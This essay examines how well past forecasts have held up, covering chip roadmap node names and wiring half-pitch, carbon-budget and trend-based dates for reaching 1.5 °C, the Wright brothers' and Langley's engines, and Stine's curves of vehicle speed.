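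By 2020 the names of chip generations no longer matched their dimensions. IEEE notes that the chips sold as "5 nm" that year had metal lines repeating every 36 nm, which makes them an 18 nm generation by the original definition. The 2001 roadmap ends with 22 nm in 2016, and continuing its three-year cycle gives 18 nm in late 2017 and 5 nm in late 2028. The chips of 2020 were therefore a little over two years late judged by their wiring, but more than eight years early judged by their name.

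The names and the dimensions were also due to separate further:

| Year | Industry name | Half-pitch of the finest wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "5 nm" | 18 nm |
| 2022 | "3 nm" | 12 nm |
| 2025 | "2.1 nm" | 10 nm |
| 2028 | "1.5 nm" | 8 nm |
| 2031 | "1.0 nm" | 8 nm |
| 2034 | "0.7 nm" | 8 nm |

In IEEE's forecasts from 2020, the half-pitch stops shrinking in 2028, near a physical limit of 7 to 8 nm that ASML also expected, but the numbers in the node names keep falling. From then on, density would increase mainly by stacking transistors in layers.

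So far, chip generations with these names have arrived on this timetable. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its "3 nm" generation at the end of 2022 and of "2 nm" at the end of 2025. The "2 nm" generation also uses the transistor design IEEE expected to become mainstream by 2025, in which the gate surrounds the current-carrying channel. But since each company chooses its own names, a "2 nm" launch in 2025 is not evidence that the half-pitch reached 10 nm that year.

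Density is closer to what Moore's law was about. A transistor's area depends on the spacing of the gates as well as the wires, and IEEE expected gate spacing to fall only from 48 to 42 nm between 2020 and 2025. Multiplying the two spacings suggests that a transistor's area would halve in those five years. Under the original definition of a node, halving the area should take one cycle of two or three years. Circuit design can also increase density, as it did in Moore's day, so this calculation understates the total gain. Still, new node names can arrive on schedule while the chips improve more slowly than the names imply.

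### Why the half-pitch dates did better

The whole industry coordinated around the half-pitch as a target, and its forecast dates in the table were wrong by at most two years, or three counting the 70 nm entry from 1994. Where the 1994 edition was wrong, its dates were too late. Clock speed depended on the half-pitch only indirectly, and its forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten. This suggests that coordinated targets are easier to date than the quantities that are supposed to follow from them.

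The 450 mm wafer failed even though it had its own row and date in the coordinated tables, but some supporting technologies arrived fairly close to schedule. IEEE credits the roadmap with setting out three major changes to the transistor in 1998: stretched silicon, a new insulator with a metal gate, and a raised, fin-shaped channel. These were in production by 2003, 2007 and 2011 respectively. The 2001 edition had suggested that low-power chips might need a new insulator by around 2005, which was about two years too early.

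Whether a date held probably depended less on coordination than on what alternatives the industry had. When EUV was late, chipmakers could still draw fine lines with repeated exposures, and they had a strong commercial reason to pay for them. They had no comparable way around the power limit on clock speed. With 450 mm wafers, the alternative worked against the forecast, because chipmakers could keep using 300 mm. This explanation is partly hindsight, and there are too few cases to test it properly, but it fits the wafer case better than coordination alone.

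The half-pitch forecasts were also easier to get right than the clock forecasts in one respect. The committee revised its forecasts every year or two, and most of the successes in the table were forecast less than ten years ahead. The 11-year forecast for 18 nm is the main evidence that the method worked over longer periods.

The accuracy of these dates was little help to many users. A software company that planned in 2003 for 15 GHz processors in 2010 could have relied on the roadmap's half-pitch dates and still found that its programs ran far more slowly than expected, unless it rewrote them to use several cores at once.

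## How does a carbon budget give a date for 1.5 °C of warming?

The roadmap's clock-speed forecasts failed because clock speed stopped rising in step with transistor speed. Forecasts of when the world will reach 1.5 °C of warming also rely on a link between two quantities, global temperature and the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have emitted. Warming caused by CO2 rises almost in a straight line with that total, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on emissions. The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below a stated level of warming. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives the number of years until it runs out, and therefore the date.

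### Why the line is nearly straight

Climate scientists established the rule in a group of papers in 2009. Matthews and colleagues (2009), in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, started from three results of climate model experiments. First, a tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming however much CO2 is already in the air. Second, the total that people can emit if the climate is to settle at a given temperature doesn't depend on when they emit it. Third, the warming from a single burst of CO2 stays roughly constant for decades to centuries. If these results are right, a forecaster can ignore when the CO2 was emitted and track only the running total.

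Other researchers that year ran simple climate models through a wide range of emission paths, and again found that peak warming depended on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. They estimated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon (3,670 billion tonnes of CO2) would most likely cause 2 °C of warming, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. According to *On the way to phasing out emissions*, a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Meinshausen and colleagues found that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050, and almost none afterwards, would limit the risk of passing 2 °C to 25%.

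Warming rises in a straight line with total CO2 emissions because two effects roughly cancel. CO2 traps heat less efficiently as it builds up. The extra heat grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so going from 380 to 480 parts per million adds about a quarter less than going from 280 to 380. But the oceans and the land also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne as the total grows, which leaves more of it in the air. A similar balance keeps the temperature steady after emissions stop. As the deep ocean warms, it draws less heat away from the surface, which warms the surface, but the ocean also keeps absorbing CO2, which cools it.

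Both cancellations are approximate, and no law of physics requires them to be exact. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, notes that land and ocean still absorb just over half of the CO2 people emit, but that these sinks may be weakening.

### From a temperature limit to a budget

The slope of the line, called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), is the warming caused per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The current central estimate is 0.45 °C.

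If CO2 were the only influence on the climate, the budget would be the warming still allowed divided by TCRE. But other pollutants also affect temperature, and their effects aren't proportional to their cumulative emissions. Methane breaks down in roughly a decade, so the warming it causes depends on recent emissions and not on the total since 1850. Aerosols, tiny particles largely from burning fuel, reflect sunlight and cool the planet, but they fall out of the air within weeks. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2025 the long-lived greenhouse gases and methane had caused 1.63 °C of warming, while other human influences, chiefly aerosols, had cancelled 0.26 °C of it. Some of that cancelled warming appears as countries clean up their air, so the budget has to leave room for it.

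The budget may also have to allow for the zero-emissions commitment, the further warming that CO2 already in the air would cause after emissions stopped. The cancellation in the ocean suggests that this warming is close to zero, though it could be somewhat above or below.

With these corrections, the budget $B$ is

$$B = \frac{T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{so far}} - T_{\text{other}} - T_{\text{ZEC}}}{\text{TCRE}} - E_{\text{since}} - E_{\text{feedback}}.$$

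Here $T_{\text{so far}}$ is the human-induced warming over the most recent decade, $T_{\text{other}}$ is the future warming from pollutants other than CO2, and $T_{\text{ZEC}}$ is the zero-emissions commitment. $E_{\text{since}}$ is the CO2 emitted since the middle of that decade. The formula subtracts it because a ten-year average describes the climate at the decade's midpoint, about five years ago. $E_{\text{feedback}}$ allows for processes such as thawing permafrost, which releases carbon.

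Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at 1.24 °C for 2016–2025 and future warming from other pollutants at 0.10 °C. Their central calculation has no separate figure for the zero-emissions commitment, which amounts to setting it at zero. That leaves 0.16 °C for CO2:

$$\frac{1.5 - 1.24 - 0.10}{0.45} \times 1{,}000 \approx 360 \text{ billion tonnes}.$$

People emitted 213 billion tonnes between the middle and the end of the decade, and the feedbacks take another 7 billion, so about 220 billion tonnes come off. The published budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. (The rounded inputs give slightly more, 136 to 140 billion.)

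### Two dates for the same threshold

At 42 billion tonnes a year, the remaining 130 billion tonnes would run out in 3.1 years, in early 2029. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) also gives 2029.

This assumes that emissions stay constant, which is reasonable over three years. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over 2016–2025, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Growth of 0.3% a year would bring the date forward by about five days, and growth of 1.7% by only a month. Large cuts would delay it much more. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero in early 2032, the same 130 billion tonnes would last twice as long, and the world would have an even chance of never crossing 1.5 °C.

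The other way to get a date is to extrapolate the temperature itself. A single year's temperature is a poor starting point. The world was 1.52 °C above the 1850–1900 level in 2024, but the natural warming of the Pacific known as El Niño had lifted it, and in 2025 it was back to 1.39 °C. Forster and colleagues therefore use human-induced warming, from which they have removed the natural swings. They estimate it with three statistical methods, which compare the temperature record with the known human and natural influences on the climate or with model simulations of their effects. Human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C per decade, so

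$$\frac{1.5 - 1.37}{0.027} \approx 4.8 \text{ years},$$

which puts the crossing around 2030.

The two dates are about a year apart, mainly because the methods treat pollutants other than CO2 differently. At 42 billion tonnes a year and 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, CO2 alone warms the planet by about 0.19 °C per decade. The actual rate is 0.27 °C per decade, so roughly 0.08 °C comes from other sources, including methane and declining aerosols. The direct extrapolation counts this warming as it happens. The budget method subtracts the whole 0.10 °C at the start, including the part that will occur after the budget has run out.

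If both trends continue, human-induced warming will be about 1.47 °C when the budget runs out in early 2029. The remaining 0.03 °C is the budget's allowance for further warming from other pollutants. CO2 emissions would have to stop by the 2029 date to stay within the budget. If they continue, warming reaches 1.5 °C in 2030. The budget date is the one needed for setting emissions targets, and the temperature date is the one needed for planning for hotter summers. Forster and colleagues add that the zero-emissions commitment, which could be positive or negative, is another reason not to expect the two dates to match.

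### How much the inputs matter

The budget of 130 billion tonnes gives an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. A planner who wants better odds has to assume that each tonne causes more warming, which makes the budget smaller. The budgets below come from Forster's team, and the dates assume emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Budget from the start of 2026 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years of emissions | Runs out |
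|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 11.4 | mid-2037 |
| 17% | 340 | 8.1 | early 2034 |
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | end of 2030 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | early 2029 |
| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | late 2027 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | September 2026 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | March 2026 |

The choice of how much risk to accept therefore moves the date by more than a decade. By December 2026 the budgets for an 83% and a 90% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C had run out.

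In the table, going from a 50% chance to 17% adds 210 billion tonnes to the budget, but going from 50% to 83% removes only 100 billion. The formula gives these two budgets at a TCRE of about 0.29 and 0.64 °C, which are nearly the same distance below and above 0.45. The budgets are less even because the formula divides by TCRE, so lowering TCRE by a given amount adds more to the budget than raising it by the same amount removes.

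These percentages cover only the uncertainty in TCRE. When Forster and colleagues also include the zero-emissions commitment, the effects of other pollutants and poorly represented feedbacks, the budget for a high chance of staying below a low limit becomes negative. A negative budget would mean the world had already emitted too much CO2, and people would have to remove some from the air to bring the temperature back down.

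Policy on other pollutants can change the budget by more than its central value of 130 billion tonnes. That value assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide, a major source of aerosols, by about 80%. Depending on how well such cuts succeed, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower. That difference is equivalent to only 0.09 °C of warming but almost five years of emissions, so the central date of 2029 could become late 2033, or the budget could already have been negative at the start of 2026.

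Small errors matter this much because cumulative emissions grow by a nearly constant amount each year, not exponentially, so doubling the remaining budget doubles the time left. The budget is also a small difference between much larger numbers, because the world is already close to 1.5 °C. An error of 0.1 °C in the estimate of warming so far is only 8% of that warming, but it changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, or more than five years of emissions.

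The direct extrapolation does not use TCRE, but it is just as sensitive to the starting point. Forster and colleagues put the rate of warming at 0.2 to 0.4 °C per decade, which gives a crossing between late 2028 and the start of 2032. They put human-induced warming in 2025 at 1.1 to 1.7 °C. If it was 1.7 °C, the world has already passed 1.5 °C, but if it was 1.1 °C, the crossing would not come until about 2040. The estimate is less uncertain than that range suggests, because the observed temperature for 2025 has a much narrower range, 1.26 to 1.52 °C, and much of the extra width comes from separating human from natural influence.

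Even so, by the formula, a revision of just 0.02 °C to estimated human-induced warming is enough to move the budget by a year of emissions. Climate Change Tracker points out that Forster's central estimate was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, although people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. The new assessment found a smaller rise in human-induced warming than expected, which offset those emissions. Different teams' estimates also vary by about this much. The Global Carbon Project, an international group that tracks CO2 emissions and sinks, put the budget from January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes, which would last until early 2030. In November 2026, its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gave the remaining budget as 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions.

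## How have the dates for 1.5 °C moved, and why?

Since 2018, the central estimate of when the world will reach 1.5 °C has moved from about 2040 to about 2030. The date would stay the same if warming followed a straight line and nobody revised the measurements. It moves when the pace of warming changes, when natural swings in temperature alter the slope of the trend line, or when scientists change their data or methods.

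### Official dates since 2018

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in its special report *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) that human activity had warmed the world by about 1.0 °C and was adding 0.2 °C per decade. At that rate, warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052. The 1.0 °C estimate is for 2017, and the remaining 0.5 °C would take 25 years, which gives 2042. The line on the report's chart reaches 1.5 °C slightly earlier, between 2039 and 2040. Meinshausen, Nicholls and Forster (2021) note in *We are not reaching 1.5ºC earlier than previously thought* that several lines of evidence supported the 2030 end of the range and only one study supported 2052.

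The 2018 report's supplementary tables contained a second, little-noticed estimate, which put the crossing at around 2035. It came from 37 scenarios in which countries cut emissions fast enough to keep warming close to 1.5 °C.

The IPCC's next major report, in 2021, based its dates on scenarios. *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C* (Hausfather, 2021) gives the best estimate as 2030 for a moderate emissions path and about 2035 for very deep cuts. Some newspapers reported that 1.5 °C would arrive ten years sooner than scientists had thought. Meinshausen and colleagues showed that these newspapers had compared a date from a straight-line projection with a date from a scenario. For similar deep cuts, the 2018 report gave 2035 and the 2021 report gave 2034.5.

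Forster's team has updated the IPCC's figures every year since 2023. In the table, the dates for 2024 and 2025 come from dividing the remaining gap by the yearly rate, as in the previous section.

| Published | Basis | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (IPCC) | Straight line | 2030–2052, with a central line at about 2040 |
| 2018 (IPCC) | Scenarios with deep cuts | About 2035 |
| 2021 (IPCC) | Scenarios | Early 2030s |
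| 2023 (Forster's team) | The IPCC's 2021 projections | Within ten years |
| 2024 (Forster's team) | 1.31 °C in 2023, rising 0.26 °C per decade | Late 2030 |
| 2025 (Forster's team) | 1.36 °C in 2024, rising 0.27 °C per decade | Late 2029 |
| 2026 (Forster's team) | 1.37 °C in 2025, rising 0.27 °C per decade | Around 2030 |

The straight-line projections from 2018 and 2026 differ mostly because of better measurement. With current data and methods, Forster finds that human-induced warming in 2017 was about 0.1 °C higher than the IPCC had said. That correction moves the 2018 calculation from 2042 to 2037. Also raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.27 °C per decade moves it to about 2032, and rounding probably explains most of the remaining difference.

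Faster warming also accounts for only a small part of the increase in the estimated rate. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2023* (Forster, Smith and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the rise from 0.2 °C per decade in the IPCC's 2021 report to its own estimate of 0.26 °C. Quoting the rate to two decimal places added 0.03 °C, new data and methods added 0.02 °C, and faster warming added 0.01 °C.

Other researchers get different dates. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, describes research that puts the rate of warming since 2015 at 0.35 °C per decade. At that rate, starting from Forster's level for 2025, warming would reach 1.5 °C in early 2029. Rasmussen (2026), in *When will we reach long term average +1.5°C?*, uses the relationship between temperature and atmospheric CO2 to estimate a crossing in March 2034, plus or minus 16 months with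 95% confidence. The early end of that range, November 2032, is still more than two years after Forster's date, so the margin looks too narrow to cover the uncertainty about which method to use.

### A date that updates every month

The European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service has a tool that fits a straight line to the last 30 years of global temperatures and extends it to 1.5 °C. With data up to December 2015, when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, the tool gives a date of March 2045, according to *World on track to breach 1.5C target by 2030*. By October 2023 the date had moved up to December 2034 (van Diemen, 2023, *Earth could exceed 1.5°C ‘dangerous climate change’ threshold by December 2034*). With data up to the end of 2025, it was around 2030, about four years away, compared with 29 years in December 2015.

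Van Diemen described the tool as new in 2023, so the 2045 date was probably reconstructed from the data available in 2015. It still shows how slowly a trend line fitted to 30 years of data responds when the pace of warming changes. If warming speeds up steadily, the line's slope equals the rate of warming at the midpoint of the 30 years, so the line ending in 2015 reflected the rate in about 2000. Forster finds that warming has sped up since the 2000s, mainly because countries have cut the air pollution that was cooling the planet. A line fitted in 2015 would have captured little of that acceleration.

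The tool also relies on an estimate of how much the world had warmed before its temperature data begin. ECMWF, the European weather centre that runs the service, estimates that this makes the date uncertain by two to four years. This uncertainty mattered little when the crossing was decades away, but by January 2025 the crossing was estimated to be less than five years away.

### Where the carbon budget went

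The remaining carbon budget has also shrunk faster than emissions alone can explain. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. By the start of 2023 the budget was roughly half that, according to CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute. Mercator Ocean's *Key indicators of global climate change* gives the figure for 2025. The last column assumes emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year throughout.

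| Budget counted from the start of | Billion tonnes of CO2 | Runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 500 | Late 2031 |
| 2023 | 250 | Late 2028 |
| 2024 | 200 | Late 2028 |
| 2025 | 130 | Early 2028 |
| 2026 | 130 | Early 2029 |

The budget fell by 370 billion tonnes between the first and last rows. Forster attributes about 250 billion of this to human CO2 emissions from 2020 to 2025. Those emissions used up the budget at the expected pace, so they did not move the date. Revisions removed the other 120 billion tonnes and brought the date forward by almost three years.

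The largest revision cut the budget by about 100 billion tonnes because updated models gave aerosols a stronger cooling effect, which means more warming will appear as aerosol emissions fall. The size of this revision depended heavily on the choice of model. In 2023, another widely used simple climate model would have given a budget of 350 billion tonnes instead of 250 billion, a difference of more than two years of emissions.

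Newer emissions scenarios removed about 10 billion tonnes, and higher measured warming removed a few tens of billions. (The parts add up to slightly more than 370 billion because all of them are rounded.)

### Revising the past

The budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes of CO2 between June 2025 and June 2026 largely because estimated human-induced warming rose by only 0.01 °C, instead of the expected 0.027 °C. The 0.017 °C difference corresponds to about 38 billion tonnes, and it moves the estimated crossing seven or eight months later on the direct extrapolation. Part of the difference comes from a new version of HadCRUT, a British record of global temperature, which slightly lowered the estimate of past warming, so part of the delay reflects revised data rather than a change in the climate.

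The budget also depends on whether the calculation uses observed or human-induced warming. The June 2025 calculation used 1.24 °C for the previous decade's warming, which matches the observed figure in Mercator Ocean's summary. The same summary lists human-induced warming as 1.22 °C. By the formula in the previous section, using the lower figure would have added about 44 billion tonnes to the budget.

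Earlier revisions moved in the opposite direction. According to the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, better methods and data, including fuller coverage of the Arctic, had added about 0.1 °C to estimated warming since its previous major report, without any additional physical warming. The estimate for 2006–2015 rose from 0.87 °C in the 2018 report to 0.94 °C in 2021.

That revision also changed what the threshold means. The number 1.5 is fixed by convention, but the climate it describes depends on how warm the world was in 1850–1900. According to the IPCC, the conditions its 2018 report associated with 1.5 °C now correspond to 1.57 °C. The world will therefore be slightly cooler when it reaches the official limit than the 2018 report described. At 0.2 °C per decade, the extra 0.07 °C of warming takes three and a half years.

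### How earlier climate projections did

Nobody can yet check the 1.5 °C dates against the outcome, but we can test many older projections of global temperature. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 of them in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, 14 from research papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from early IPCC reports. Each projection included future temperatures and the forcing behind them, meaning the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.

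The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures measured between its publication and 2017, or the end of the projection if that came first. They counted a projection as consistent if the 95% range for its difference from the observed trend included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because actual emissions differed from the assumed ones. To separate the two causes, Hausfather and colleagues compared each model's warming per unit of forcing with the real-world ratio. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed. Five of the seven that had failed the first test passed this one, so their errors came mainly from the assumed forcing, which depends largely on human behaviour. One projection that had passed the first test failed the second.

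Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to warm, so their temperatures responded too strongly. They also left out every influence except CO2, which made the forcing too weak, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The test is also fairly lenient, because a projection can pass when natural swings make the observed trend too uncertain to rule it out.

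Emissions matter less for the 1.5 °C date than for more distant thresholds. In all of the IPCC's 2021 emissions scenarios, the best estimate for reaching 1.5 °C fell between 2027 and 2035. For 2 °C, Hausfather gives best estimates of 2041 with very high emissions and 2052 with moderate ones, and with deep cuts the world probably never reaches it. Dating 2 °C therefore requires forecasting decades of human decisions as well as the physics.

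### Why confirmation will come late

2024 was the first single year above 1.5 °C, but El Niño had raised its temperature, so it did not settle whether the world had crossed the threshold. Carbon Brief's *What record global heat means for breaching the 1.5C warming limit* explains that a strong El Niño can add up to 0.2 °C, and Forster estimates that 2024 was 0.15 °C above the human-induced level. In 2020 the World Meteorological Organization had put the chance of at least one such year by 2025 at one in four. IGCC expects another within four years.

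Scientists average over many years to remove these swings. In its 2021 report, the IPCC looked for the first 20-year period with average warming of 1.5 °C, and Hausfather takes the midpoint of that period as the crossing date. But this means a crossing can't be confirmed until ten years later, as the information service Climate Change in Australia points out. If the world crosses in 2030, the average for 2021–2040 will not be complete until the start of 2041.

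In 2023, the climate scientist Richard Betts and colleagues proposed a quicker method, which combines the latest ten years of observations with model simulations of the next ten. It gives an immediate answer, but half of that answer is a forecast, so later data could reverse it. Another quick method is to fit a trend to the observations and use its current value. This avoids the forecast but can lag if warming is speeding up. Forster's yearly estimate of human-induced warming is a third option, but its wide range already includes 1.5 °C.

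A single hot year gives some information about the long-term average. If natural swings add at most about 0.2 °C, a year at 1.5 °C implies underlying warming of at least 1.3 °C. Warming at 0.27 °C per decade would cover the remaining 0.2 °C in a little over seven years. So unless warming slows sharply, 2024 probably falls within the 20-year period that will average 1.5 °C. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025, partly by checking lower levels of warming that the world had already passed.

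## What did trends in engines and aircraft speed predict?

The 1.5 °C limit is a known number, but it is hard to tell when the world has passed it. With powered flight, anyone could see whether a machine stayed in the air, but before 1903 nobody knew for certain which measurement to follow or what value it had to reach.

### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that the trend to follow was the power-to-weight ratio of engines. An aeroplane has to lift its own engine, so an engine too heavy for its power will never leave the ground. Birds show that flight is possible at the power-to-weight ratio of their muscles. In the late 1800s, a forecaster could have plotted this ratio for successive engines, extended the trend to find when engines would match bird muscle, and expected a flying machine within a few years of that date. In Kokotajlo's graph, engines match bird muscle around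 the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903.

Kokotajlo wanted a precedent for using the arrival of brain-scale computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He calls the case of flight weak evidence, and would like someone to study other cases in which engineers tried to match something in nature, to see whether flight was typical.

He chose the ratio before he had any engine data. Halfway through a first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine, found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, and hired an assistant to collect the rest of the data. Choosing the ratio first is better than trying many measurements until one fits. But he already knew when powered flight had been achieved, and the forecaster in his argument is imaginary. The data are also rough. The bird muscle figure comes from a single species, the assistant could not find figures for many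 engines, and many of the steam engine weights include the whole locomotive.

### The better engine that failed

Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had a far better engine than they did in 1903. He launched his piloted machine, the Aerodrome, twice that autumn. It crashed both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

| | Langley's Aerodrome | Wright Flyer |
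|---|---|---|
| Engine weight | 120 lb | 180 lb |
| Power | 52 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Weight per horsepower | 2.3 lb | 15 lb |
| Result in 1903 | Crashed at launch, twice | Flew for up to 59 seconds |

Langley's figures come from a letter by his assistant Charles Manly, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*. The Wrights' figures come from their mechanic, in *1903 Engine*, which adds that the engine gave nearly 16 horsepower, at least for a time. At that output, it would still weigh 11 pounds per horsepower. Manly gave the weight of the "engine proper", so counting accessories might narrow the gap a little. According to Google Arts & Culture, no engine beat the ratio of Manly's until 1906.

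If the Wrights' engine had about as much power for its weight as bird muscle, Langley's had five or six times as much as bird muscle, and it had been good enough for flight for some time. *Note 28*, a set of notes on engine history, reports that Langley's engine produced 40 horsepower by April 1902. Even if that version weighed twice as much as the final one, it had more power for its weight than the Wrights' engine, which flew 20 months later.

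*Note 28* blames the crashes on a weak structure. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which repeats text from the National Air and Space Museum, also blames the aerodynamics and the control system. Langley was mainly concerned with the engine, and he simply scaled up the small unpiloted models he had flown in 1896, although their design did not suit a larger machine.

The Wrights put their effort into control. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering. He thought the first two were already partly solved, because people knew how to build engines light and powerful enough. In *Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, the brothers complained about experimenters who mounted expensive machinery on "wings which no one knew how to manage".

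Langley had also concluded much earlier, in 1891, that flight was possible with the engines of the day, since some steam engines weighed less than 10 pounds per horsepower. The engine the Wrights flew with weighed more per horsepower. A steam engine also needs a boiler and water, so this comparison may understate the weight of steam power. But a forecaster who believed Langley would have expected flight in the early 1890s.

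The experimenters' requirements varied a great deal:

- Langley calculated that the full-sized Aerodrome would need 24 horsepower.
- The Wrights wanted at least 8 horsepower from an engine of 150 to 180 pounds, according to AviationPros. That is about 19 to 23 pounds per horsepower.

Langley's estimate was too low for his own design. When pilots tested a repaired Aerodrome in 1914, 35 horsepower could not keep it in the air for more than five seconds. The Wrights had needed only 12 horsepower. The power needed for flight therefore depended heavily on the rest of the machine, and the power of bird muscle was not a sharp threshold.

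Kokotajlo's reasoning allows for this. He points out that with engines 100 times more powerful for their weight, even crude designs would fly, so better engines make every other problem easier. He concludes that engines determined the decade in which people first flew, and that who flew first depended on insight and experiment. The Langley case is consistent with that, but it shows that a forecaster who followed only engines could have been a decade early, because flight required learning to steer as well as a powerful engine.

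### A speed curve from 1953

The speed needed to stay in a low orbit, about 17,300 mph, is a much better threshold because physics fixes it in advance. One group is supposed to have predicted almost exactly when it would be reached. Stine, a rocket engineer turned research manager, writes in the 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research made the forecast in 1953. They plotted the highest speeds people had achieved, from walking to jet aircraft, and extended the curve. Their curve reached orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth altogether, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957.

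An ordinary exponential would have given a much later date. Test pilots first passed Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, in 1953. That is about 1,320 mph at high altitude, so orbital speed was 3.7 doublings away.

| Assumed doubling time | Basis | Orbital speed reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Long-run growth in aircraft speed | About 1991 |
| 6 years | Mach 1 in 1947 to Mach 2 in 1953 | About 1976 |
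| 1 year | Needed to match Sputnik | Late 1957 |

Stine says science-fiction writers, himself included, used a plain exponential and expected space flight around 1975, which fits the middle row. The Air Force group must have drawn a curve that grew faster than exponentially, or started it from rockets, which by 1953 had flown several times faster than any aircraft.

Stine is the only source for the story. He wrote it more than three years after Sputnik, and nobody seems to have found a copy or description of the curve from before the launch. He may have heard the story first-hand, since he worked closely with a former head of the Air Force office. But shortly after Sputnik, Stine himself forecast that the first person would reach orbit in 1967, six years too late, so he was evidently not relying on the curve then.

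The launch date had a lot to do with a scientific calendar and the rivalry between two governments. Scientists had been planning an International Geophysical Year for 1957–58 since an informal meeting in 1950, according to *Exploring the Unknown*. The Soviet announcement of the launch, reproduced by Nebraska Studies, describes the satellite as part of that programme. If the group really did predict late 1957 from a curve, some of its accuracy was probably luck.

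Trend curves were of some use at the time because informed opinion was very cautious. According to the introduction to Stine's essay, the director of a leading planetarium said shortly after Sputnik that he expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. In 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Two years later it asked again and correctly predicted people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. By then the experts had watched two years of launches, and they probably learned more from those than they would have from a speed curve that started at walking pace.

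### Envelope curves

Stine had noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle followed an S-curve. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905 and levelled off. Aeroplanes started slower, at 30 mph in 1903, and reached 500 mph by the late 1930s. Each time one vehicle approached its practical limit, another based on a different idea overtook it. An envelope curve is the line drawn over the top of these successive S-curves. *Forecasting, Technological*, an encyclopedia article, lists envelope curves among the standard forecasting techniques.

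An envelope is useful because it can keep rising after every technology beneath it has levelled off. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft would have missed the jet. But the envelope rises only if somebody invents the next vehicle, and its past slope is weak evidence of whether anyone will.

Stine's envelope also steepened so quickly that it went vertical. He found that it curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The simplest curve with this property is

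$$v(t) = \frac{C}{1982 - t},$$

where $v$ is speed, $t$ is the year and $C$ is a constant. On this curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the curve passes through orbital speed in 1961, when the first person reached orbit. Speed then doubles by the middle of 1971, again by late 1976 and again by the middle of 1979. It passes the speed of light less than five hours before the end.

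This curve would have been quite accurate for a few years. It gives 25,000 mph in 1967, and Apollo crews flew at nearly that speed in 1968 and 1969. Crewed vehicles have gone little or no faster since.

Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, a message to a discussion list, attributes the failure to Stine's drawing one line through four or five unrelated histories. He compares this to runners, who keep breaking records but will never run a mile in a tenth of a second. The energy needed also rises without limit as a vehicle approaches the speed of light. Stine's answer was another curve, which showed that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. By the same method, he concluded that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

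The envelope could pass orbital speed because the vehicle it needed already existed in outline in 1953. Engineers knew how rockets worked and could calculate how large a rocket had to be, and governments were paying for long-range missiles. The envelope failed afterwards because there was no such vehicle for near-infinite speed. Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would achieve it, but he took the curve as a sign that a breakthrough must be coming. In the chip roadmap, that target would have been coloured red, meaning that it had no known solution.

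The Technium describes a slide by George Whitesides, then chief executive of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, that plots the top speed of human vehicles on a logarithmic scale. The line rises for two centuries and then stays flat for several decades. Whitesides noted that vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if the earlier growth resumed.

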